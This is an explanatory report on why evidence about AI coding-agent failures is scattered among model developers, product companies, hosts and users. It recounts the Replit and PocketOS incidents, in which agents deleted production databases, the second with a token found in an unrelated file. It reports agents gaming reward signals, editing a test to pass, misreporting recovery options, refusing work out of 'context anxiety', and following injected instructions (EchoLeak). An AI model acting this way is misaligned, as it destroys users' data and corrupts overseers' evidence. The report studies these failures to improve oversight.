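There are good reasons to limit what developers keep. A coding agent's prompts may contain source code, customer records and passwords, and someone could steal any stored copy. The customers that Anthropic consulted also had legal and contractual concerns. If another company stored their data, they would have to notify their own customers and update contracts. Many also work under rules about who may read material such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, so they wanted their own staff to do any review.

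The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, applies to personal data and requires organisations to justify how long they keep it, but it does not ban 30-day logs in general. Willing's claim that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR is therefore too broad.

These protections can hinder investigations. Ezell and colleagues accept that a fuller investigation may be impossible under zero data retention, and privacy controls slowed one of Anthropic's investigations in 2025 even though the company had logs. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers store complete inputs and outputs from both the model and the scaffold by default, with timestamps and anonymised session identifiers. They suggest keeping these logs longer when an agent does riskier work, such as helping users make financial decisions. They also suggest restrictive criteria for zero data retention,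 which they think could reduce some incidents, such as misuse.

One objection is that the organisations with the strongest claim to zero data retention are often those where a failure could do the most harm, including banks and hospitals. If a developer turns them down, they may choose a competitor or run an open-weight model, and the developer would see even less. They may also stay on an older model. Anthropic let customers eligible for zero data retention keep using its earlier models on their existing terms, so its stricter rule produced no new logs from those who did.

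Events in 2026 came close to testing the proposal. For almost three months, Anthropic made zero data retention effectively unavailable for its most capable models. It then made exceptions after customers complained and its main competitor announced an alternative. This suggests that one developer will struggle to keep strict criteria while its competitors offer zero data retention. The episode is weaker evidence about whether strict criteria would help explain agent failures, because Anthropic designed its rule to detect misuse.

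A possible compromise is to let more customers qualify, but only if they keep their own logs for a fixed period and produce them after a serious failure. Anthropic already recommends, but does not require, that its customers on Foundry log their activity on at least a 30-day rolling basis. The condition would need some means of enforcement because, in the shop's case, the product company would have to hand over a log that might show its own tool sending the deletion to the live database.

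## What product companies and tool providers see

Besides the wrong address, a product company's log of the shop's run could show which version of the scaffold the engineer was using and whether the engineer approved the deletion or had set the product to run such commands without approval.

Microsoft advises teams that build agents to log prompts and responses, the origin of any retrieved material, each tool call with its arguments, and the permissions in effect. In its example, one agent delegates a web search to another. The second agent fetches a page that contains hidden instructions and passes them to the first, which follows them and forwards confidential documents to an outsider. Error rates and response times stay normal, so a company that monitors only those would not notice the leak. To reconstruct it, the company would need to know where each piece of text in the prompt came from.

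Scaffolds can also change a command after the model has written it. *The hidden inefficiencies in AI coding (and how we find them)* describes a fault that affected 18% of sessions in Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. The model kept using a command for changing folders that Kiro doesn't allow, and it failed every time. Kiro now silently rewrites the command into a form that works, runs it, and sends the model a reminder of the correct pattern. The model developer's log therefore contains only the original command, while Kiro has both versions and could compare them to find a bug in the rewriting code.

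### Whether users keep the work

The most detailed public account of product-side signals comes from Cursor, which sells a coding agent. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe two ways Cursor judges whether the agent did a good job. The first is "Keep Rate", the fraction of the agent's proposed code changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. It falls when users rewrite the code themselves or ask the agent to fix it. The second uses a language model to judge from the user's reply to the agent's first attempt whether the user is satisfied. A user who moves on to the next feature probably is, and one who pastes in an error report probably isn't.

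A model developer that has the conversation can also read such replies, but it can't calculate a Keep Rate without access to the code after the run. Cursor also has a tool, Cursor Blame, that traces saved code back to the request that produced it, according to *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026).

These signals can reveal differences too small for anyone to notice by reading individual sessions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how Cursor uses such signals to train Composer, its own coding model. When Cursor compared versions of the model on real users, the improved version's edits persisted 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

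A single measure can mislead, though. ZenML's summary of Cursor's work on code completion reports that a new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the new model mostly cut suggestions that they would have rejected.

Composer also learned to exploit the signals. Cursor at first discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Keep Rate alone would not have revealed the second behavior, since it covers only the changes an agent proposes. Cursor found it because it also tracked how often Composer edited anything.

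Production data is still valuable because tests have weaknesses too. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who worked on Composer, says a model can sometimes tell whether its environment is fake, and it behaves differently in training than in production.

None of Cursor's signals would have detected the shop's failure that day. The agent deleted a table and proposed no code, so Keep Rate had nothing to track. The engineer believed the job was done and moved on, which Cursor's method would classify as a success. The failed redemptions would count against the agent only if the engineer pasted the error into the same product the next morning.

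### How other companies monitor their agents

Few companies appear to measure agent failures extensively. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams that run agents and a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had a system in production or a pilot. Of the 31 who answered a question about evaluation, 74% had people check the agent's output, 52% had a language model judge it and 42% used fixed rules. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark (a set of tasks with known correct answers) and relied on user feedback, production monitoring and experiments that compared versions on real users.

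Some teams combine human review with a model judge. The judge gives each response a confidence score, and experts review the responses that score low. The team also checks a random sample of those that score high, which can catch mistakes the judge made despite a high confidence score.

Many product companies find out late whether their agent got the right result. Programmers can run tests within minutes, but one team in the study, which builds an agent that handles insurance approvals, may learn of a mistake only through a financial loss or a delay to a patient's treatment. By then the model developer may have deleted its log.

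Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their professional networks and AI events, and they caution against treating their percentages as fixed estimates for the whole industry. But *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) similarly concludes that few organisations can reliably assess the quality of an agent's output in production beyond error rates and response times, both of which would have looked normal in the shop's case.

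A lack of software is probably not the main obstacle. *Agent System Operations* (2026) compares many commercial and open-source monitoring tools. In its sample log, an agent splits a refund request into a policy check, a call to the refund service and a verification step, all recorded under one identifier. A log like this makes it easy to find the step that failed, but someone still has to decide what counts as a failure when every step is logged as successful.

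### Reasoning that passes through unread

Product companies could once see more of a model's reasoning. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, whereas the Claude 4 models return a summary. Google made a similar change to Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, and OpenAI had withheld the raw text since releasing o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024. On the newest Claude models, Anthropic omits even the summary unless the customer asks for it.

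The encrypted copy still has to pass through the scaffold, because a model that pauses to call a tool needs its earlier thoughts when the result comes back. Unless the developer stores the conversation, the scaffold returns the encrypted block with the tool's result, and the developer's server decrypts it for the model's next prompt. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes looking for the model's reasoning in Claude Code's logs on a personal computer and finding a 600-character signature with no text.

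A product company can break this process by accident. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* says customers must return Gemini's encrypted blocks in later requests. Helix, which makes a platform for running agents, describes one such failure in *Adding support for Gemini thought signatures* (2026). Software between the agent and the model expected OpenAI's format and lost the blocks, so the model's first tool call worked but the next request failed with no useful error message. Helix fixed the fault by storing the blocks and putting them back.

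The reasoning can also disappear without an error. A Claude model can read the encrypted reasoning blocks of only certain other models. If a user switches from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5 mid-task, Anthropic's API drops the earlier reasoning, and the second model continues from only the visible conversation. If the second model then made a mistake, the product company would have to explain it without having read the reasoning that the model lacked.

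Product companies can still see some traces of the reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that customers can see how many tokens the model used for reasoning and can request a summary. Several recent Claude models also write short progress notes between tool calls, which customers can choose to receive as summaries. In the shop's case, the product company might receive a note that the table had been idle for a year and that the model was about to remove it. The note might not show whether the model had considered that a live program could still read the table.

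### Why developers withhold it

Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* quotes several reasons OpenAI gave in 2024 for hiding the models' chain of thought from users, including user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought itself. To keep the reasoning useful for monitoring, OpenAI wanted to avoid training the model to make it presentable, because that could teach the model to leave out its bad intentions. Unpolished reasoning may contain material that OpenAI doesn't want users to see, but hiding it also prevents customers from monitoring it.

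The competitive reason is that rivals could use the text to train cheaper models that imitate the original, a technique called distillation. Anthropic's documentation gives only "preventing misuse" as its reason. Google's Logan Kilpatrick, quoted in VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*, said very few users of the Gemini app read the model's thoughts.

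Some customers who build agents complained to Google that they could no longer diagnose faults and had to guess why the model had failed. In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Google staff agreed that the summaries were not detailed enough for debugging. They also suggested that raw thoughts might become "a critical requirement of all AI systems" as agents grew more complex. A year later, according to Google's *Gemini thinking*, the API still returned an encrypted signature and an optional summary.

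OpenAI's own *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) supports the customers' complaint. It states that monitoring a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. A product company using a closed model has to rely on actions and outputs.

Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI researcher at Arizona State University, doubts that the loss is so great. Kambhampati told VentureBeat that most users can't make sense of raw reasoning, and mentioned a model that wrote 30 pages of "pseudo-English" to solve a simple planning problem. Kambhampati and colleagues also point to experiments in which models trained on false reasoning with correct answers performed as well as models trained on carefully chosen reasoning. If so, the reasoning text may not explain how a model reached its answer.

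But reasoning text can be useful to an investigator even if it doesn't faithfully explain the model's behavior. If the shop's model had repeatedly mentioned a "test database", an engineer at the product company would have a good reason to check which database the tool was using, even without proof that those words caused the deletion.

### Changes behind an unchanged model name

A product company also can't observe how the developer trained the model, so it has to learn the effects by using the model. Heule and Katz report that OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to edit files in different formats. Both companies' models can use either format, but they make more mistakes with the unfamiliar one. Cursor therefore gives each model its own prompts and tools, and spends weeks adjusting them when it gets early access to a new model.

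One model developed what Cursor's staff called "context anxiety". As the conversation grew longer, it began to refuse work and suggest that the task was too big. Cursor reduced the behaviour by changing the prompt, but only the model's developer could investigate the training that produced it. The change also left fewer examples in Cursor's later traffic, where the developer might have found them.

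New model versions can be disruptive even when they are better overall. Some teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had built prompts and tests around a particular model's behavior, so an upgrade could break them. One team kept old models running alongside the new ones for this reason.

A new version of a model normally has a new name, but a model developer can also change the software that serves a model, or replace a preview version, while customers keep sending requests to the same address. In the *Massive Regression* thread, Google acknowledged that it needed to warn developers before making changes, and it promised early notice and clear guidelines on stability. In a later thread, *Missing Gemini thought summaries*, a developer asked, "Did something change in the API?" and reported that summaries had suddenly stopped arriving for requests that used to return them.

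A product company that suspects a fault doesn't know whether other customers have it too. It may also have too few records to show that anything has changed. Suppose a serving change raises the share of sessions with a malformed tool call from 1% to 1.5%. In a product with 500 sessions a day, the average daily count would rise from 5 to 7.5. The count normally varies by two or three from day to day, so the company would need about a week of data to be reasonably confident of the increase. In a product with 50,000 sessions a day, the average would rise from 500 to 750, and the company could notice the same day.

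Cursor sorts tool errors by cause, such as invalid arguments, a timeout or an outage at another company. It then calculates a normal error rate for each tool and each model, because models make different mistakes at different rates. An unusual rise triggers an alert, but the alert doesn't establish whether the model's developer changed the model or Cursor changed something in its own product.

Product companies can also change the model without their users knowing. Cursor's Auto option chooses the model for the user, and Jackson and colleagues write that Cursor can release an improved version of its Composer model behind Auto as often as every five hours. A user who reports that the agent behaved differently in the afternoon than in the morning may be right, but only Cursor would know which version ran.

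### Several models, private code and customers' machines

Of the 22 deployed systems for which Pan and colleagues had an answer, 59% used more than one model. Cursor offers every major frontier model as well as its own. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, it built Composer 2.5 from the open weights of Moonshot's Kimi 2.5. Cursor can therefore read Composer's full reasoning, but not that of the closed models it also sells.

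If a user switches models during a conversation, the new model receives a history that another model wrote, which may include calls to tools the new model doesn't have. Cursor adds instructions to warn the new model about this, but either model could still have caused a mistake that appears soon after the switch.

Product companies can also learn from users switching models. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a promotional article about Cursor, mentions that Cursor studies what makes a programmer quietly switch away from a model in the middle of a task. The abandoned model's developer would probably learn nothing from the switch, because in its log the conversation would stop, as it does when a user is satisfied.

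Privacy also limits what a product company can see. Pan and colleagues found that 69% of deployed agents retrieve confidential data. If a customer's settings prevent the company from storing prompts or code, it may have only error codes and counts. It can still calculate a Keep Rate for customers who share more data, but those customers may not be representative, because a hobbyist's project can easily fail in different ways from a bank's payment system.

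The agent may also run on the customer's own computer. Cursor has built a restricted environment for such agents on macOS, Linux and Windows. If the shop's engineer had used a local agent, the settings page with the wrong address might never have left the shop's computers.

### What a tool provider can tell

The agent used the shop's credentials, so the shop's database host couldn't distinguish the agent's statement from any other the shop sent. An agent's permissions may not identify it either. One team in Pan and colleagues' study gives its agent the same access rights as the person using it, which is sensible for security because the agent can't open anything the person couldn't.

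Agents that use a web browser are even harder to identify. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes OpenAI's Operator, which types, clicks and scrolls much as a human does. If it books a flight on an airline's site, the airline's records might look the same as those for an ordinary customer. Unusual speed might suggest automation, but it wouldn't identify the model or the product company.

The tool provider has reliable evidence about its own service. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that ends its run by saying it has booked a flight. The actual outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database, which the airline can check immediately. But the airline never received the agent's message, and if no reservation was made, there is no entry to investigate, so the airline has no reason to check until the passenger complains.

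Some tools are themselves agents, with their own models and scaffolds. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, argues that evidence fragments when agents delegate decisions across companies' APIs. The paper is theoretical and presents no data, but its argument fits how these services work. Each company records the request it received and the answer it gave, but someone else holds the reasons for both.

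A large tool provider could still find patterns that no single product company could. The shop's database host might record that a table was deleted and that the shop asked to restore it from a backup the next day. With such records from hundreds of customers, the host could calculate something like a Keep Rate for deletions by agents from many companies. It would first have to separate the agents' deletions from those of human engineers, who also sometimes delete the wrong table.

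## What users see and how they find out

The shop whose database table disappeared knows what the engineer meant to delete, which customers can't redeem their points and what it will cost to compensate them. It has much less evidence of the cause, because it depends on the engineer's partial record of the run.

Users can lose even this partial record. In a thread on Cursor's forum, *Cloud Agent running for >1 hour just disappeared*, a user reports that an agent's remote machine vanished mid-run, along with the agent's files and the log the user had been keeping of its actions. Cursor's bug form has a field for the model that was running, and the user entered "Auto", which doesn't identify one.

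### Faults that users find weeks later

A missing table causes an error the first time a program needs it, but after other mistakes everything still seems to work. Suppose the shop gives one point for every pound spent, and its code adds up an order and rounds the total down. The engineer asks an agent to simplify that code, and the new version rounds each item down before adding. An order of three items at £4.99 each used to earn 14 points and now earns 12. One of the shop's tests checks for 14 points and fails, so the agent changes the number in the test to 12, and every test passes.

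Few customers would notice two points missing from an order. The shop might discover the mistake six weeks later, when an accountant compares points with sales. At 1,000 such orders a day, customers would have lost 84,000 points by then.

The shop's version history would still show both changes and their dates, but it might not show whose mistake this was. If the engineer asked for points to be calculated per item, the agent followed instructions and was right to change the test. Checking this requires the original request. After six weeks, a model developer that keeps logs for 30 days would have deleted its copy, and the engineer may not remember the wording.

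Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, recommend keeping evidence long enough for people to discover an effect and respond, with different periods for different kinds of action. They also recommend preserving selected records once a dispute begins, but this would not help the shop, because its log is gone by then.

The two real cases below both involved damage that was hard to miss, so they are poor evidence of how users discover quieter faults.

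### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells a coding agent and hosts the software that customers build with it. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, tried the agent in a 12-day experiment. On 18 July 2025 he reported on X that it had deleted the production database, which holds a business's live data. He said this happened during a code freeze, when nobody should change the software.

Lemkin had the instructions and the conversation, and could see that the database was missing. According to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), he posted screenshots in which the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and ignored an instruction to show all proposed changes first.

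The agent also told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature could not restore the database. Lemkin soon corrected this in a post, reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025): "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) describes the recovery as manual, so it is unclear how much of it the feature did by itself.

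Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data, and called this "unacceptable". He announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode for the agent. NDTV reports that he also promised a refund and a postmortem. Only Replit could introduce the automatic separation, and Lemkin's conversation with the agent might not have shown that it was needed.

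Repairing the damage can also remove evidence of it. According to Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*, a rollback covers the "AI conversation context" as well as database changes. A user who returns the project to an earlier point may therefore lose the part of the conversation that shows what the agent did. Lemkin had already published screenshots, but a user who restored the data before complaining might have nothing to attach unless Replit had kept a copy.

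### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. An AI agent deleted the company's production database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes that Cursor's agent was running Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. He says the agent ran into mismatched credentials and tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

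The agent deleted the volume that held the live database, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions. Crane writes that the deletion took nine seconds.

Crane contacted Railway's management within 10 minutes. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct the missing bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and Stripe payment records. Stripe kept billing some newer customers who were missing from the restored database.

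Crane knew what the loss was doing to PocketOS's customers but could not tell whether it was permanent. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, but that Railway also kept off-site copies for disasters. In *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, Leib (2026) quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, restored the data within 30 minutes of finding out. Crane had complained in the original post of more than 30 hours without a clear answer. Both accounts can be true if most of the delay came before the request reached someone who knew about the copies and could restore the data from them.

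Crane and Railway also disagreed about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full access and could not be restricted. Abdelwahab responded that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the choice was not obvious when creating a token. Railway's account is probably more reliable, because Railway built the system and Crane had seen only the part that customers use. Crane's complaint is still useful evidence that a customer could create an overly powerful token without realising it.

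Crane's and Abdelwahab's accounts support each other on the command, the token and the absence of any delay before deletion, but they are not independent evidence of why the agent acted. Railway's API handled the request the same way it would handle one from a person or an automated script, so Railway could not have learned from the request that the agent was trying to fix something else. Abdelwahab's description of the agent's decision presumably came from Crane.

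Railway has since changed its API to give customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, as its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced. Its dashboard already had this protection. ABC News, which published Leib's article, asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported seeing no statement from either company about its part in the deletion. Leib's article mistakenly calls Cursor "Railway's AI code editor". A user who makes the same mistake could easily complain to the wrong company.

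The table compares the evidence in the two cases. "Probably" marks records that the company would ordinarily have but has not confirmed having.

| | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| User's records | Instructions, conversation, screenshots | Conversation, project rules, the token, the deletion command |
| Product company's records | Session log (probably) | Session log at Cursor (probably, depending on privacy settings) |
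| Host's records | Database and backups at Replit | Token permissions, off-site copies and, probably, a log of the request at Railway |
| Who spoke publicly | Lemkin and Masad | Crane, Cooper and Abdelwahab |
| Who repaired the damage | Lemkin, with Replit's rollback | Railway, after PocketOS had begun rebuilding by hand |
| Is the model developer known to have received the session? | No | No |

Despite the "No" in each case, the model developer may still have had a record of the session. The public exchange about Replit did not establish whose model the agent was using. In the PocketOS case, a Claude model processed the requests, but whether Anthropic could read them afterwards depends on how Cursor bought access and on what terms.

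If Anthropic had a log, it may have been unusually informative. Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, apparently in the same conversation, so the log would contain both the mistake and the complaint. Anthropic could also have learned of the case from the news without finding that log, since Crane's post had 6.8 million views within days.

### When an agent explains its own failure

The agent's reply, which Crane presents as a written confession, is much weaker evidence than that term suggests. When a user asks an agent why it did something, the model generates an answer from the conversation so far. It has no record of the process that produced the earlier command, so it can repeat facts from the conversation accurately and still give a plausible but false reason for what it did.

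In its reply, the agent wrote that Crane had never asked it to delete anything, which anyone with the full conversation could confirm. It also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That would be more credible if the model had written something similar before it sent the command, when nobody had yet accused it of a mistake.

The agent claimed that it had violated every principle it was given, but the evidence it cited does not establish this. The rule it quoted prohibits destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code, but the agent deleted a storage volume through Railway's API. The deletion clearly went against the rule's purpose, but an investigator would need the actual instructions to know whether any of them covered it.

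How a user asks can also determine what kind of explanation the agent gives. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that Replit's agent, when asked to score its own behaviour, gave itself 95 out of 100 on a data catastrophe scale. The score has no defined meaning, although it looks precise. The agent's statement that it "panicked" has a similar problem, because a log of commands could not show whether the word described anything in the model.

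Mistakes about recovery can do further harm. If Lemkin had believed the agent and never tried the rollback, the data might have stayed lost. Trying it showed that the agent's answer was false. Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up the answer or did not know what recovery options existed, but the wording of the answer did not show which.

Futurism's *Claude AI deletes company database* warns that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's self-diagnosis and so is not fully reliable. The warning applies to the explanation of why the agent acted, but much less to the deletion and the token, which Railway confirmed. An agent's explanation can still suggest where to look, as long as someone checks it against a record made before the user questioned the agent.

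### An audit of public documents

Shi and DiFranzo also examined how much the public can learn about the controls around agents. They chose 63 documents that described an agent's workings in some detail. Of these, 46 were research papers and 17 were other sources, such as technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. One researcher recorded whether each document clearly described certain functions, described them partially, left them unclear or showed that they were absent.

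Thirty-seven documents clearly described traces or other monitoring. Only two clearly described recovery, meaning a way to undo, pause, compensate for or otherwise repair an effect outside the agent. Retrying the task alone did not count. Only one clearly described a way for a person to contest an action and get a review or remedy. That document presented a general framework for designing AI systems that people can challenge and did not describe a working agent.

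The gap is smaller if partial descriptions count, with 60 documents covering traces, 40 covering recovery and 29 covering how to contest an action. Many documents mentioned rollback or feedback without explaining what a user could undo or who would answer a complaint.

The choice of documents probably explains some of the difference. Researchers usually write papers to show what an agent can do, and they have little reason to describe a complaints procedure. But the other 17 documents showed the same pattern: nine clearly described traces, one clearly described a way to contest an action, and none clearly described recovery. This makes the finding more convincing, although 17 is a small number and no second researcher independently checked the classifications.

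Shi and DiFranzo limit their conclusion to what is publicly visible, which can be misleading. In the PocketOS case, Crane quotes Railway's documentation as stating that "wiping a volume deletes all backups." A researcher relying on that sentence would have concluded that PocketOS could not recover its data, but Railway had copies elsewhere. The audit therefore can't establish how many products lack a means of recovery, but it suggests that users will often struggle to find out whether one exists, as Crane did for more than a day.

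People who never used the agent have even less evidence. Shi and DiFranzo propose giving them an identifier for the action that affected them, the name of the responsible organisation and a way to request a correction, without exposing the whole trace. The people waiting for rental cars that Saturday had only a confirmation email for a booking the rental company couldn't find. They could complain to the rental company, which could complain to PocketOS, but neither the customers nor the rental company had the agent's session to pass on unless Crane supplied it.

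## How reports reach the model developer, and where they stop

A customer who can't redeem points, the engineer who ran the agent, or someone on the product company's support desk could report the shop's missing table. None of them would ordinarily think to tell the model developer, and the customer and the engineer may not know which company that is.

Reports from people matter because automatic monitoring misses many failures. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The share could easily be higher for mistakes like the shop's, which left every log looking normal.

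### Failures that nobody reports

Many failures produce no complaint. The user may not notice, as when the shop's code rounded down loyalty points for six weeks. Users may also blame themselves. The shop's engineer asked the agent to delete unused tables, and a colleague pasted the wrong address, so the engineer could reasonably conclude that the agent did nothing wrong. Even a user who does blame the agent may tell nobody, because restoring a table from a backup can take less time than describing what happened.

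A user who does complain will probably go to the product company, which takes the payment and puts its name on the product. The table below compares this route with the others. Companies publish little about support desks and account managers, so the rows on them describe what would ordinarily happen.

| Channel | Evidence attached | Who reads it first | Reply to the sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback command in the developer's own product | Full conversation, including code | Model developer | No individual reply promised |
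| Public issue tracker | Whatever the user is willing to publish | Maintainers, other users and bots | Sometimes, and often only from a bot |
| Social media | Screenshots and the user's account | Anyone | Unpredictable |
| Product company's support desk | A description, plus the session if the company kept it | Product company | Usually |
| Account manager or early-access contact | Examples, test results and error rates | Model developer's staff | Usually |
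| Security disclosure programme | Steps to reproduce the flaw | Developer's security staff or a contractor | Varies, and may be automated |
| Public incident database | News articles and public posts | The database's editors | Not from the developer |

### Feedback from inside a product

Model developers get their best evidence from feedback commands in their own products. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, a Claude Code user who runs the /feedback command sends Anthropic the full conversation, including code. Anthropic keeps it for five years, compared with the usual 30 days for business customers, so it is unlikely to be deleted before anyone looks at it. The user can also open a public issue on GitHub.

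Claude Code sometimes asks users how a session is going and records only their rating. It may then ask whether Anthropic can look at the transcript. Users who agree upload the conversation, any subagents' transcripts and the raw session log from their computer. Anthropic keeps this data for up to six months. Having the subagents' transcripts avoids the problem of linking their requests on the API. But the shop's engineer would have answered before the redemptions failed.

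These tools are least available where Anthropic already has the least visibility. The /feedback command is off by default when Claude Code runs through Bedrock, Google's Vertex or Microsoft Foundry, and organisations with zero data retention never see the question about transcripts.

When a user presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button in Anthropic's chat products, Anthropic saves the whole conversation for up to five years. But it excludes raw content from connectors, which link Claude to services such as Google Drive, unless the user has copied that content into the conversation. If a connector returned misleading data, the saved conversation could contain Claude's mistaken answer without the data that caused it.

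Ezell and colleagues note that OpenAI's users can include a conversation ID with a complaint, which lets the company find the logs. Google's thumbs-down button offers labels such as "Took a harmful action". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that when they used the button, they received no acknowledgement and could not track the report.

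User feedback can be valuable in an investigation, and Anthropic relied on it in one about Claude Code. But if the shop's engineer gives a thumbs-down in another company's agent, the rating goes to that company, which decides whether to share it.

### Public issue trackers and social media

Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI all have public pages on GitHub where users can report problems. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (2026) counted 14,804 issues for Claude Code, 7,988 for Gemini CLI and 3,883 for Codex. These totals include feature requests as well as bugs.

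The company may never reply to a report on one of these pages. *Characterizing Visual Accessibility Issues in AI Developer Tools* (2026) found that accounts associated with the maintainers took part in 4.2% of visual accessibility reports for Claude Code and 2.8% for Codex, compared with 66.4% for GitHub Copilot.

Neither closing a report nor labelling it "completed" establishes that anyone fixed the problem. About 87% of the Claude Code reports were closed, mostly by bots, but only 11.3% of those were labelled completed, or about one in ten of all reports. Codex closed only 33.8% of its reports but labelled two-thirds of those as completed, or more than one in five of all its reports. Codex therefore looks worse by closure rate but better by completion rate.

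These complaints concerned the tools' interfaces, so the figures may not apply to reports about a model's decisions. Such reports could be harder to resolve because the team that maintains the tool may have to pass them to the team that trains the model.

Evidence can also be lost while a report waits. Bots closed Claude Code reports after a median of 29.4 days. If nobody read a report before then, a log of the same session kept for 30 days would be about to expire. For Gemini CLI, *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) found a backlog that settled at around 1,800 open issues and a median resolution time of 10.84 days, which would usually leave time to find such a log if the user reported the problem promptly.

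The shop would also have good reason not to publish its full log, which might contain customers' names or database passwords. If the engineer removed everything sensitive, they might also remove the tool description that led the model to treat a live database as a test one.

Posting on social media can get a much faster response. Crane's post about PocketOS reached millions of people, and Railway's chief executive restored the data. But Railway could identify the missing volume from its own records, whereas a model developer would need to find the right session among many customers' traffic. Most users also have far smaller audiences than Crane.

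### What the product company passes on

Suppose the shop calls the product company's support desk. An engineer there opens the session, finds the live database's address in the settings and adds a check that blocks deletions from live databases. The company tells the shop about the fix and closes the complaint.

This is a good repair, but the model developer never learns that its model treated a table with no new rows as unused. The model could make the same mistake in another company's product. Product companies have made real repairs in the scaffold, such as Kiro's rewritten commands and Cursor's prompt changes for "context anxiety", although either company may also have told the model's developer.

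Microsoft fixed a security flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot after researchers reported it. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private information. According to Ezell and colleagues, the public advisories don't explain why the agent complied. The model may have mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's request, or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. Better filters in Copilot could protect its users in either case, but the model's developer would need to know which happened to train the model properly.

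Confidentiality is one of several reasons a product company might not pass a complaint on. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, note that customers' expectations of confidentiality affect which companies in the supply chain can get information. The shop may have agreed to let the product company read its session but not forward it.

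Liability may also discourage reporting. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that developers may avoid documenting their models' risks because the records could help someone prove negligence. A product company could avoid reporting a failure in detail for the same reason, since the report to the model developer would be a written record that the company's own tool sent a deletion to the wrong database.

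The company may also find it easier to switch models than to report the failure. If one model keeps deleting tables it shouldn't, the company can send database work to another model the same day, while a correction from the developer might take months. A correction would also help competitors that use the same model. A company such as Cursor competes directly with Anthropic's Claude Code, so it may not want to show Anthropic how its own agent works.

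But product companies also depend on model developers. A prompt can reduce an unwanted behavior without eliminating it, and the company has to retest each workaround when a new model arrives. If a fault affects most of a company's customers and no competing model is as good, reporting it is clearly worthwhile. Companies with early access to a model have an even stronger reason to report problems, since those they report before release may never reach their customers.

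Faults are therefore most likely to reach the developer this way if they are frequent, easy to demonstrate and hard to work around. A large customer can send error rates from thousands of sessions to its account manager, and these are much stronger evidence than one user's complaint. The shop's deletion is unlikely to reach the developer this way, because it happened once and the product company could prevent a repeat with a simple check.

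There is little public evidence of how often such reports change a model. Customers who complained did not persuade Google to restore access to Gemini's raw reasoning, but a developer has less reason to refuse when customers ask it to stop its model from deleting live data.

### Reports that a developer can't reproduce

A complaint that reaches the model developer may still contain too little information to be useful. In *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and how the user reached the model, for example through an API or a product such as Cursor. Most of the reporting systems asked only for the model's name or left the rest to an open text box.

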